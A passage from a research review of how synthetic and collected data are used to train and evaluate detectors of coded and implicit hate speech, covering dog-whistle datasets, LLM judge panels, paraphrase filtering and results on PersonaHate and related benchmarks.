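The alternative is to search real posts for codes that communities have already adopted. For known dog whistles, this means separating covert uses from ordinary ones. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for the terms in Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. They found about 7.1 million passages, but a keyword search can't show which are coded.

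Kruk and colleagues first tested whether language models could find and explain dog whistles unaided. Google's Gemini did best, correctly defining the dog whistle or correctly answering that there was none for 73.5% of 100 sentences, compared with 47.3% for crowd workers. They judged this too unreliable and gave the models an easier task. GPT-4 received a term, its covert meaning and about ten passages, and had to identify which passages used the term covertly. They had GPT-4 judge each of 100,000 sampled passages three times and kept only those it marked as coded every time.

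The result, Silent Signals, contains 16,550 passages with 298 different dog whistles, or an average of about 56 real uses for each. Kruk and colleagues checked 400 of the passages by hand and found that 85.3% were correct. Some of the errors were coded uses with a meaning missing from the glossary. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but several Reddit users had applied it to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises the figure to 89.4%. In most of the remaining errors, the speaker referred to a covert meaning without endorsing it.

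Silent Signals removes much of the need to place documented codes in synthetic sentences. A generator might write more varied sentences about "cosmopolitans", but the real ones show how people use the word and which other words surround it, which a generator can only approximate. Silent Signals can't supply codes that were missing from the glossary, since Kruk and colleagues searched only for listed terms.

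#### Searching for unlisted codes

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, set up a test of whether software can find unlisted dog whistles. A program receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the other four fifths. Sasse and colleagues scored the programs by F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because a person has to review every proposed term:

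F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

They also built their own program, EarShot. It converts every post into an embedding and finds the posts closest in meaning to those that contain a known dog whistle. It can then either use a language model to pick out the dog whistles, or discard posts that a classifier labels harmless and extract keywords from the rest.

The table gives EarShot's best result on each collection.

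| Collection | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16,000 Reddit posts from Silent Signals | 20.3% | 56.3% | 0.233 |
| About 300,000 posts from Gab, a far-right platform | 14.8% | 1.7% | 0.057 |
| 7 million tweets | 10.0% | 1.5% | 0.046 |

Older methods, which mostly look for words used in similar contexts, scored at most 0.059 on any collection. EarShot did much better on Reddit, but GPT-4 had judged every post in that collection to contain a dog whistle. On Twitter, EarShot missed more than 98% of the hidden terms. Asking a language model directly raised recall on Twitter to 60%, but fewer than 1% of its proposals were correct. The classifier also tended to pick out open hate, so on Gab the program returned mainly explicit slurs.

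Sasse and colleagues report that newer terms were among the hardest to find, along with ambiguous ones such as "Federal Reserve" and "Willie Horton". That is discouraging, because the purpose was to find new terms. The test may also overstate the programs' performance, because its "unknown" dog whistles all came from a published glossary that could have been in the language models' training data.

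A narrower search did better in *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024), which focused on antisemitism on platforms popular with extremists. The search started with 659 posts that contained known antisemitic expressions. A program extracted frequent phrases of two or three words and removed those that mentioned Jews openly, which left 94 candidates. It then compared the contexts of each candidate with those of the known expressions, using a language model further trained on 56,000 similar posts.

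By the researchers' own standard, 29 of the 94 candidates were antisemitic. The program flagged about 38 phrases, a list that a human monitor could check in an afternoon. About 24 of those were correct, which gives a precision of 63%, a recall of 83% and an F1 of 0.72.

Many of the terms the program found were already well documented, including "white genocide" and "deep state". Kikkisetti and colleagues acknowledge this, and they treat the rediscovery of known codes as evidence that the method works. If a phrase was missing from the glossaries, they searched the web for it and counted it as antisemitic only if the first page of results linked it to antisemitism. They would therefore have counted a code too recent for anyone to have written about as a mistake.

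#### Invented and collected codes compared

Collected codes have the great advantage that people already use them. Publishing them also doesn't risk putting a new code into circulation, as publishing an invented one does. But collection always lags behind use, because a program can't find a code until enough people have posted it, and the results on Twitter suggest that it may miss most codes even then.

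A model can coin any number of code words in advance, but a coined word is directly useful only if a community later chooses the same one. A model might occasionally guess a metaphor, because stereotypes suggest some images more readily than others, but it is very unlikely to guess arbitrary substitutions like those of "Operation Google", where nothing about the word points to its meaning.

A detector needs training examples of both coded and ordinary uses of a word, or it will learn to flag the word itself. People have already written both kinds for a collected code, but for a coined one, only the ordinary uses can come from real posts, and the coded uses must be synthetic. The detector could then tell the two apart by style alone, as RAKSHAK might have done with tidy grammar, and learn nothing about the code.

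### Learning the code or learning the pattern

The obvious objection to coined codes is that a detector learns nothing useful from a code no community uses. Suppose researchers give a common word a hateful meaning and train a detector on 100 sentences that use it that way. If the detector learns that the word signals hate, it will flag only people who use the word normally, because nobody uses it hatefully. An uncommon word would cause fewer false alarms, but the training would still be wasted.

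Defenders of coining can reply that the particular word doesn't matter. If every training sentence contains a different coinage, the detector can't rely on any of them and has to use the surrounding text. It might then learn to detect when a harmless-looking word appears where the name of a group would normally be, amid contempt or talk of a conspiracy. A detector that had learned this pattern of substitution could recognise codes it had never seen.

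Some evidence suggests that such patterns carry over to new words. Keh (2022), in *Exploring Euphemism Detection in Few-Shot and Zero-Shot Settings*, trained RoBERTa-large, a medium-sized language model, to decide whether a marked expression in a sentence was a euphemism. The data contained 1,965 sentences with 129 everyday expressions, such as "weed". The F1 score was 0.836 when the expressions in the test sentences also occurred in the training sentences. It fell to 0.740 when all the test expressions were new, so the detector had evidently learned something more general than a list of expressions.

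Keh also held back whole categories, and performance on them varied by subject. The F1 was 0.895 for euphemisms about drugs, 0.688 for politics and 0.615 for sex. These differences are rough because some of the test sets were small, with only about 45 sentences on sex.

But this detector had an easier task than a hate speech detector would. Keh marked the suspicious expression in every sentence, so the detector never had to find it. The expressions were also missing only from the data used in the last stage of training. RoBERTa had already been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, where "weed" is a common word for cannabis. A newly coined hate code would not appear in that text with its covert meaning.

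Results from Firoozfar and colleagues suggest that describing coding methods to a model helps it detect some kinds of code more than others. They added a description of 11 general ways people hide meanings to GPT-5.4's prompt, which raised its macro F1 on posts from TikTok and Bluesky from 0.771 to 0.839. One of the largest gains came on codes with a fixed rule, such as "161", which stands for "Anti-Fascist Action" because A is the first letter of the alphabet and F the sixth. The share of these coded posts that GPT-5.4 found rose from 59% to 95%, though there were only 63 of them. For ordinary words with a new meaning, as in most dog whistles, the share rose by only 15 percentage points.

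This difference makes sense because someone who knows that numbers can stand for letters can decode a number or respelling they have never seen before. No comparable rule connects "cosmopolitan" to its antisemitic meaning, which a reader has to learn from other people or work out from context. Firoozfar and colleagues also found that 14.8% of the coded expressions in the posts they studied combined two or more mechanisms. Some new codes therefore recombine familiar mechanisms, and a detector trained on many synthetic combinations might recognise them.

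Even so, giving a large model a description is different from training a detector on invented examples. With the description, GPT-5.4 also more readily marked expressions as coded, and the share of marked expressions that really were coded fell from 79% to 71%. The posts covered many subjects besides hate, so a detector would also need to identify what each substitution was hiding to avoid flagging harmless algospeak.

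Coining codes is thus most justified where the codes follow a rule, and synthetic respellings and number codes would be enough there, with no need to invent meanings. For arbitrary code words, a few real examples may help more. When Keh gave the detector just three sentences containing each new expression, its F1 rose from 0.740 to 0.825, nearly its score for familiar expressions. If hate codes behave similarly, finding three genuine uses of a new code would recover most of the lost performance. To test this, researchers would have to train one detector on coined codes and another on the same number of collected codes, then test both on real codes that came into use later. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

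## How the generated examples are labelled and checked

A detector learns from labels, so researchers have to know whether each synthetic text is hateful. The easiest method is to label by construction, which means labelling each text as the kind they asked the generator to write. These labels are wrong when the generator doesn't write what they requested. Researchers can instead have people or programs read each text and judge it, but these judges can misread the text, especially if it is coded hate, which people write so that outsiders will misread it.

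### Labels taken from the request

Labelling each example by the type of text requested works best for harmless text. In ToxiGen, for example, annotators confirmed a far larger share of the "harmless" labels than of the "hateful" ones. Prompts for hateful text often produce something mild, while hate seldom results from a harmless prompt.

Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, used the method only for harmless text. They tested whether language models can recognise reports of antisemitic incidents, such as vandalism or harassment. Their two collections of real reports, with 4,410 and 4,522 entries, contained only antisemitic incidents, so a model that always answered "antisemitic" would have scored perfectly. They therefore needed reports about Jewish or Israeli people in which nothing antisemitic happened.

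The lead researcher wrote 12 phrases for positive events, such as a Passover seder or a Jewish folk dance class, and gave each a plausible date. A program combined the phrases with 111 universities and 1,422 American towns and cities, and GPT-4o wrote short news reports for every combination, 25,056 in all. Halevy and colleagues drew random samples to match the sizes of the two real collections. They labelled every report "not antisemitic" because they had given GPT-4o only harmless events to write about.

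The researchers read 30 of the reports and found no mistakes. This is a small check, since 30 reports would contain no mistakes about 4% of the time even if one in ten of all the reports were wrong. An error rate that high is unlikely here, because nothing would have led GPT-4o to turn a report about a dance class into one about an antisemitic incident. The researchers were more concerned that synthetic reports might differ in style from real ones, and they advise further validation of any result that depends on synthetic reports.

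GPT-4o labelled none of the synthetic reports as antisemitic. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, wrongly flagged 1.56% of them, and 13.36% when the prompt also defined antisemitism and its types. GPT-4o's perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy, because it was judging its own writing and the events were all easy cases. An accidental fire at a synagogue would have been a harder test. The reports would also make poor training data without further work. The real entries are a sentence or two long, whereas GPT-4o was writing news articles, so a detector could learn to tell the two classes apart by length.

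### Paraphrases that lose the hate

Another way to label by construction is to have a model paraphrase a real post and give the paraphrase the original's label. *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the label still fits. The researchers took about 30,000 posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, 26% of them hateful, and had three openly available models from 2023 (Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral) paraphrase each one. They then discarded paraphrases that were nearly identical to the originals.

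Two annotators with expertise in hate speech read 3,000 of the paraphrases, half of them based on hateful posts. Almost half of the 3,000 had a different label from the original post, and most of these had changed from hateful to not hateful. So at least close to half of the paraphrases of hateful posts were no longer hateful, and possibly far more. In some of these cases, the model refused to paraphrase the post or only described it. Such failures made up 14% of Llama 2's output, 11% of Mistral's and 5% of Mixtral's. A few labels changed from not hateful to hateful because a model paraphrased a harmless, sarcastic post as a serious opinion.

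The paraphrases were also oddly formal. One model turned a crude demand to stop into "kindly halt this conduct". In a separate set of 500 real and synthetic texts, the annotators correctly judged whether a human or a machine had written the text 88% of the time. Three quarters of the texts were synthetic, so always answering "machine" would have scored 75%.

Casula and colleagues also listed the ten words most characteristic of hateful texts about each type of group. Slurs dominated many of the lists for the original posts but were absent from the lists for the paraphrases, which had words such as "individuals" and "foolish" instead. Over a third of the paraphrases no longer mentioned the group that the original was about, most often when the original was about gender, race or sexuality.

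Removing slurs from hateful posts to produce implicit hate speech leaves text that is much more formal than most online insults. A detector trained on this text might learn to associate formal language with hate. Casula and colleagues warn of a worse error, in which the detector treats ordinary words such as "woman" or "homosexual" as signs of hate.

Newer generators seem to write less stiffly. Annotators gave the texts in PersonaHate, written by models from 2024 and 2025, an average of 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.47 for real posts. However, *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) reports that toxic texts by Llama 3 and Qwen3 rely on a few stock insults. Qwen3 used one swear word over 15,000 times, more than twice as often as the most common toxic term in the human data. Models trained on these texts to rewrite toxic language politely did worse than models trained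 on human examples.

The loss of hatefulness may persist too. *ToxiGAN* (2026) warns that safety training can still keep language models from writing truly toxic examples, and reports that text from Mistral and GPT-4 gave less consistent gains than text from its own method. Nobody appears to have repeated the paraphrasing experiment with models released in 2026, so the current size of the problem is unknown.

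### Six judges and a vote

Zhang and colleagues used six automatic judges to label PersonaHate. The prompts could not determine the labels because they asked for positive and negative views of each group, and a negative view isn't necessarily hate. Four judges were general language models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 2), and two were moderation tools (OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard 3). The language models received a definition of hate speech and answered yes or no. A text counted as hateful if at least four of the six judges classified it as hateful. Unreadable answers counted as abstentions, which made it harder for a text to reach four votes.

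To choose the threshold, the researchers ran the judges on 14,385 human-written Twitter and Gab posts from the HateXplain dataset and compared the judges' votes with the human labels.

| Votes required | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 78.4% | 67.8% | 95.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 of 6 | 82.6% | 74.2% | 91.8% | 82.1% |
| 5 of 6 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 80.4% |
| 6 of 6 | 67.6% | 85.2% | 30.7% | 45.1% |

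Four votes gave the highest F1, though it was barely higher than the 81.8% Gemini and Claude each achieved alone. The test was also easier than real moderation, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the posts that HateXplain labels "offensive" rather than hateful. Detectors often confuse the two. Tonneau and colleagues found that profane or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group made up 38% of the tweets their detectors scored highest for hate. The panel's precision would probably have been lower with such posts included. HateXplain also doesn't mark which posts are coded, so the test can't show whether four votes is a sensible threshold for coded hate.

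Most of the generated texts did not become hateful examples. The researchers gave each of the eight generators 155,380 prompts and got 791,283 usable texts in total. Besides open refusals, they looked for texts that discussed hate speech in the abstract or added a disclaimer, which a simple search for phrases like "I cannot" would miss. They report that this second check caught a further 8.6% of the output, but they give the number of texts as 791,283 both before and after it, so it is unclear how many it removed.

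The judges labelled 109,788 of the usable texts hateful. The yield is low only partly because some prompts asked for positive views. Even if every hateful text came from one of the 621,520 prompts for negative views, fewer than 18% of those prompts produced one.

For the training set, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 hateful and 1,000 non-hateful texts about each of 34 groups. Only atheists and heterosexual people had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts (872 and 854), so the researchers used the same number of non-hateful texts for each of them. The final set had 67,452 texts, half of them labelled hateful. As in ToxiGen, this balance keeps a group's name from predicting the label. In the full collection, the judges had labelled 27.0% of the texts about Jews hateful, but only 3.5% of those about atheists.

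### Agreement with human readers

To check the labels, three people independently judged each of 400 texts, chosen to include both clear and disputed votes. The panel's label matched the human majority on 87.0% of them. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them answers "hateful". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The panel and the human majority had a kappa of 0.727, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 52% of the texts:

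κ = (0.870 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) ≈ 0.727

Pairs of human annotators had an average kappa of only 0.411, but this doesn't show that the panel is a better judge than a person, because a majority of three reduces the effect of individual quirks that lower agreement between any two people. The 0.411 also looks too low. All three annotators agreed on 281 of the 400 texts, so pairs agreed on about 80% on average. With the same chance agreement as above, their kappa would be about 0.58.

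The panel matched the annotators on 276 of the 281 unanimous texts (98.2%). It matched the majority on 348 texts overall, so it matched only 72 of the 119 texts on which the annotators disagreed (61%), which is not much better than chance. Annotators probably disagree more often about coded hate than about open hate, because only some of them know the code.

If neither the annotators nor the judges recognise a code, however, they will agree that the text is harmless, which will raise kappa. ToxiGen's annotators made this kind of mistake when they rated the sentence thanking "MGTOW" harmless. A high kappa is therefore good evidence that the judges label open hate as people would, but weak evidence that they recognise coded hate.

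### When the judges miss the code

Researchers want synthetic examples of coded hate because existing detectors miss it. If they check the examples with similar software, it may label the best-disguised ones harmless. They would then discard those examples or, worse, add them to the training set as harmless text, which would teach the new detector to make the same mistake.

#### How often judges miss it

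Existing moderation software misses enough implicit hate to make this a realistic concern. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that AutoMod, the filter on the streaming platform Twitch, caught 6% of the hateful examples from ToxiGen and 7% of those from the Implicit Hate Corpus. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that moderators based on language models also had difficulty with subtle hate and implicit bias. Even GPT-5.4, which is newer than any of PersonaHate's judges, missed many of the coded posts that Firoozfar and colleagues gave it.

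Voting can widen the gap between how often judges recognise open hate and coded hate. Suppose that each of six judges recognises 95% of open hate but only half of coded hate, and that their mistakes are independent. If a text needs at least four votes to pass, 99.8% of open hate would pass, compared with 34% of coded hate. Real judges tend to miss the same texts, which would bring the figure for coded hate closer to 50%, but open hate would still pass far more often.

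In PersonaHate, 87,602 of the texts labelled "non-hate", or 13%, received two or three votes for "hateful". If Zhang and colleagues sampled the non-hateful half of the training set at random, two or three judges had called about 4,300 of the 33,726 texts in that half hateful. Many of these may be harmless. Nobody appears to have measured how many contain coded hate, which would require people who know the codes to read a sample.

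Four of the six judges had also generated texts for the collection, so they sometimes judged their own writing. About 4% of the texts from each of the three commercial generators, all of which were also judges, were labelled hateful, compared with 15% to 19% for the open generators. The commercial models may have written milder texts, but the published figures don't rule out that they judged their own style leniently.

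#### What filtering does to the training data

Casula and colleagues tested such a filter on their paraphrases. They trained a classifier on the original posts and discarded every paraphrase it labelled differently from the original. Then they trained detectors on the filtered and unfiltered paraphrases and tested them on three collections: held-out posts from the original source, tweets labelled for offensive content, and HateCheck. The table gives the macro F1 of RoBERTa-large, with ranges across the three generators.

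| Training data | Share labelled hateful | Original source | Offensive tweets | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 26% | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Unfiltered paraphrases | 26% | 0.754–0.772 | 0.675–0.687 | 0.603–0.665 |
| Filtered paraphrases | 2–4% | 0.802–0.808 | 0.525–0.539 | 0.346–0.371 |
| Originals and unfiltered paraphrases | 26% | 0.809–0.812 | 0.583–0.593 | 0.558–0.619 |
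| Originals and filtered paraphrases | about 16% | 0.813–0.816 | 0.527–0.531 | 0.451–0.464 |

The filter removed roughly nine out of ten paraphrases labelled hateful, and most of the improvement on the two unfamiliar collections disappeared with them. Filtering helped slightly on the original source, so a researcher who tested only on posts like the training data would have concluded that the filter was worth using.

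It is less clear that the filter removed good examples of implicit hate. Many of the discarded paraphrases were no longer hateful, so the classifier had classified them correctly. Casula and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered texts helped by adding vocabulary, or by making detectors rely less on keywords common in the original posts. The wrong labels may also have helped, because a detector trained on mild sentences labelled "hateful" will flag more text. This is an advantage on tweets labelled for offensiveness, a broader category than hate.

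The number of texts that survive such a filter can vary widely. *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* (Casula, 2024), the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, compared 16 set-ups. In each one, a generator wrote 50,000 texts meant to be hateful, and a classifier trained on only 1,000 real posts selected up to 15,000 to keep. Thirteen set-ups kept 10,000 or more, but one version of the OPT model was left with about 500 hateful texts and two versions of Flan-T5 with about 300 each. Annotators found that some set-ups had produced only nonsense, so the classifier was not always the cause of the low numbers.

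More surviving texts didn't reliably improve the detector. Its F1 on hateful posts was 0.683 with the 500 texts from OPT. With 15,000 from another version of the same model, it was 0.652, the same as with no synthetic texts.

#### Whether a detector can outgrow its judges

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues on newer kinds of hate suggests that a detector doesn't have to repeat all of its judges' mistakes. They used human-written posts on six topics, including anti-Asian hate, vaccines and masks. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 85.5% on anti-Asian hate but 39.0% on hate about masks. The scores were 77.6% and 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 65.9% and 12.4% for OpenAI's moderation service. The researchers attribute the low scores to missed hate, and report that Gemini caught only 3% of the hateful posts about masks. That figure can't fully account for Gemini's score of 28.2%, because a recall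 of 3% would limit its F1 to about 6%.

They then generated 540 texts on the six topics, labelled them with the same kind of panel, and trained Llama 3.1 on them. Llama 3.1's overall F1 rose from 61.0% to 76.7%, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o-mini, the best of the three judges. If the judges erred mainly by missing hate, their hateful labels were probably reliable. Training on equal numbers of both labels could then have taught the detector to flag hateful posts more readily than the judges did.

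This can work only if the judges accept some examples of each kind of hate. If they reject every sentence containing a particular code word, that word will appear in the detector's training data only under the label "non-hate". Researchers who generate coded sentences know what each code means, so they can reduce this risk by telling the judges. Kruk and colleagues told GPT-4 what the codes meant when they had it sort real posts for Silent Signals.

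Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts or members of the targeted communities review texts on which the judges still disagree. PersonaHate stores all six votes with each text, so reviewers could start with the 87,602 disputed ones. They would also need to check some of the texts that no judge marked as hateful, because all the judges may have missed a code.

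## Whether detectors trained on the examples improve

Detectors usually score higher after training on synthetic hate, but much of the gain is on text that language models wrote or on collections of mostly open hate. The largest set of results comes from PersonaHate. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on its balanced set of 67,452 texts and tested them on four collections. Three of these, HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech, contain posts that people wrote on Twitter, Gab, YouTube and Reddit, while language models wrote the texts in the fourth, HateBenchSet. The researchers removed offensive posts from any collection that labelled them separately, so the detectors only had to separate hateful text from harmless text.

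### PersonaHate on four collections

The simplest test used general language models that had not been trained to recognise hate. The best was DeBERTa-v3, which is small by current standards, with 184 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). After training on PersonaHate alone, it reached an average F1 of 77.5% across the four collections, compared with 74.3% for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 73.6% for OpenAI's moderation service. BERT, an older model of the same type, reached 73.4%.

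Zhang and colleagues also further trained existing detectors and Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the score for the machine-written collection separately from the average for the three human-written ones, which is calculated from the paper's scores.

| Detector | HateBenchSet, before | HateBenchSet, after | Human-written, before | Human-written, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
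| DeBERTa-v3 | – | 88.9% | – | 73.7% |
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4% | 86.8% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1% | 87.1% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4% | 87.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7% | 87.1% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 78.3% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 75.9% |

The paper reports a statistically significant average gain for every model in the table that had a "before" score. For the four existing detectors, nearly all of the gain comes from HateBenchSet. On human-written posts, two of them hardly changed and Cardiff-RoBERTa got slightly worse, losing 6.2 points on Davidson. These detectors had already learned from human-labelled hate, and PersonaHate mostly taught them to recognise machine-written hate. That is useful if machine-written hate becomes common online, but it doesn't help with the codes people use. ToxiGen's detectors showed a similar gap between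 synthetic and human text.

Llama 3.1 is the exception. Its average over all four collections rose from 70.7% to 78.4%, and it gained as much on human posts as on synthetic ones. It had not previously been trained to detect hate speech, so it had more to learn, including where to draw the line between hateful and harmless posts. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, had even more to learn, and its average rose from 9.1% to 67.4%. At 9.1% it was hardly doing the task at all, and a few thousand real posts might have helped it just as much, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

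HateXplain is also not fully independent of the training data, because the researchers used it to choose the four-vote threshold for their labels. The effect is probably small, because one threshold can't carry much information about the test posts.

#### Variety and volume

Zhang and colleagues argue that PersonaHate works more because of its variety than its size. To test this, they trained DeBERTa-v3 on smaller sets that covered fewer target groups or came from only one generator. The paper's text and tables differ by more than three points on some results. The figures below come from the tables.

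| Training texts | Target groups | Generators | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 70.8% |
| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 72.6% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 72.4% |
| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 74.7% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 76.4% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 8 | 74.3% |
| 34,000 | 17 | 8 | 75.6% |
| 51,000 | 34 | 1 | 76.5% |
| 67,000 | 34 | 8 | 77.6% |

With the number of texts held constant, using eight generators instead of one added 6.3 points in the smaller sets and 4.0 in the larger ones. Covering more groups added 1.8 and 2.3 points, respectively. The paper gives a gain of 10.2 points for group coverage, but that figure appears to compare 2,000 texts about one group with 10,000 texts about 34, so part of the gain is due to the larger number of texts.

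Variety seems to help, and variety of generators seems to help more than variety of targets. In the lower half of the table, a detector trained on 10,000 texts about five groups did better than one trained on 34,000 texts about 17 groups, which is harder to explain. The choice of groups may have mattered, or the scores may vary more between runs than the table suggests. The last 57,000 texts added only about a point, so anyone repeating the work could probably stop much earlier.

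The personas made the texts more varied, but it remains unclear whether they improved the detectors, because none of these comparisons left the personas out.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 to detect hate against 12 groups for which it had performed badly on HateBenchSet. Training on about 2,000 texts about the group being tested raised its average F1 from 28.1% to 55.6%, and training on the full set raised it to 79.9%. They conclude that training on hate against one group helps a detector recognize hate against others. That is plausible, since detection of hate against men improved by only 2.6 points with texts about men and by 46 points with the full set. But the full set was more than 30 times as large, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more texts from the effect of including other groups.

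#### Six newer topics

Llama 3.1 improved after Zhang and colleagues trained it on 540 synthetic texts about six newer kinds of hate, which is the most encouraging result for keeping detectors up to date. The table gives its F1 score for each topic, along with the scores of two commercial models that had no special training.

| Topic | Llama 3.1, before | Llama 3.1, after | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Opus 4.6 |
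|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Asian hate | 67.0% | 83.8% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Russia and Ukraine | 65.2% | 77.9% | 81.5% | 71.6% |
| US Capitol riot | 55.0% | 73.7% | 57.9% | 27.1% |
| Vaccines | 59.9% | 73.0% | 54.7% | 34.5% |
| Age | 49.8% | 68.5% | 52.1% | 40.8% |
| Masks | 58.4% | 70.4% | 39.0% | 29.8% |
| All topics | 61.0% | 76.7% | 69.8% | 58.8% |

Llama 3.1 improved on every topic, and two older detectors trained on the same texts gained 6.7 and 11.6 points overall. These are large improvements for 540 examples.

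Differing definitions of hate speech may explain part of this. The commercial models did well on the two topics where the target is an ethnic or national group. The definition that Zhang and colleagues gave their judges covers traits such as origin and religion, but not age, political views or attitudes to masks. If the commercial models worked from a similar definition, some of their apparent misses were correct by that definition, and Llama 3.1 may have learned the broader definition used in this collection.

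The paper also doesn't report a score for a Llama 3.1 trained only on the general PersonaHate set. Training on that set raised the model's F1 by 7.7 points on the four main collections, so some of the 15.7-point gain here might have come without any texts about the new topics.

The topics weren't new to the generators either. The pandemic, the Capitol riot and Russia's invasion of Ukraine all took place before 2023, and PersonaHate's generators date from 2024 and 2025, so their training data presumably included a great deal about all three. It would not include a code that came into use after the generator was trained, so someone would need to explain the code to the generator first.

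### Paraphrasing 51,000 harmful messages

In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (June 2025) targeted implicit hate directly and had much more trouble. They started with four general collections of harmful posts (Waseem, Davidson, Founta and HateXplain) and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase about 51,000 openly harmful messages as implicit hate, which took around 136 hours of computing. They then trained BERT either with each paraphrase added alongside its original or with the paraphrase replacing the original. Every paraphrase kept the label "harmful".

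Both attempts failed. BERT didn't converge, meaning its errors never settled at a low level no matter how long it trained. Changing the training settings didn't help.

Almohaimeed and colleagues think the paraphrases were too implicit for a model of BERT's size. One example is a remark that people from some country "need to take more responsibility", which many readers wouldn't recognise as harmful. When a large share of the "harmful" examples look like this, a small model finds few features that separate them from ordinary opinions, so training on them is almost like training on random labels.

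The results in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. They tested six detectors on tweets from US extremist groups, many of them implicitly hateful, and none reached a macro F1 of 0.50. The same detectors scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on posts from Gab and Reddit. They then gave the rarer class more weight in training, without adding any new text. On the extremist tweets, this raised the macro F1 of the two largest models, from 0.48 to 0.57 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemma-7B. It lowered the scores of all the smaller models, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.48 to 0.40. Small models seem to gain little from giving more weight to examples that they can't tell apart.

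But the labels may also have been wrong. Almohaimeed and colleagues describe the paraphrases as accurate but report no systematic check by annotators, and in the study by Casula and colleagues, paraphrasing often removed the hate. If that happened here, there was no pattern for BERT to find. The training settings could have contributed too. Almohaimeed and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model, to one millionth or less. BERT's developers recommended rates at least 20 times as high. The same low rates worked on the original posts, so they can't be the whole explanation.

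#### Paraphrasing a selected part

Almohaimeed and colleagues had more success when they changed only the posts that seemed to be causing the detector's mistakes. To find these posts, they built a test of 500 texts, half of them harmful, with the help of GPT-4o and two human experts. They trained BERT on one of the four collections and noted which of the 500 texts it got wrong. For each mistake, a program looked for the closest training posts with the same label that BERT had wrongly given.

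If BERT labels an insinuation about immigrants "harmless", for example, the program finds the ten training posts labelled "harmless" whose embeddings are most similar to it. Some will be insinuations that the original annotators missed, and others will be harmless posts that resemble one. The researchers removed the posts it found, retrained BERT and repeated the process, up to 16 times for one collection. The share of posts picked out ranged from 6% in Davidson to 49% in Waseem.

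They then compared leaving out the selected posts, having GPT-4o relabel them, and relabeling them while also adding implicit paraphrases by Llama 3. The table gives the F1 for each approach, averaged over three collections of implicit hate that BERT had not seen in training.

| Training collection | Original | Selected posts removed | Relabelled | Relabelled, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
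| Waseem | 0.456 | 0.554 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Davidson | 0.498 | 0.527 | 0.549 | 0.548 |
| Founta | 0.516 | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.534 |
| HateXplain | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.566 |
| Average | 0.504 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.549 |

All three treatments helped, by about 0.04 on average, but the synthetic paraphrases contributed almost none of that gain. Relabelling alone gave an average of 0.548, and adding the paraphrases raised it to 0.549. The paper's headline gain of 12.9 points matches a case in which the researchers removed posts from the Waseem dataset and added none.

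For three of the four training collections, recall rose from about 0.60 with relabelling to 0.65 with paraphrases. F1 barely moved, so the detectors must also have raised more false alarms. That trade-off might suit a platform whose moderators review every flagged post, but it might annoy users on one that deletes posts automatically.

The scores are hard to interpret. For one test, the paper reports an F1 of 0.512 and a recall of 0.064, but a recall that low would limit the F1 for hateful posts to about 0.12. The researchers must have calculated F1 another way, probably by including performance on harmless posts. They also chose the best round of post removal by hand, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data.

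The repaired collections compare fairly well with real examples of implicit hate as training data. BERT trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus had an average F1 of 0.543 on the other two implicit collections, while BERT trained on the relabelled and paraphrased HateXplain had an average of 0.549.

### GPT-3 and six collections

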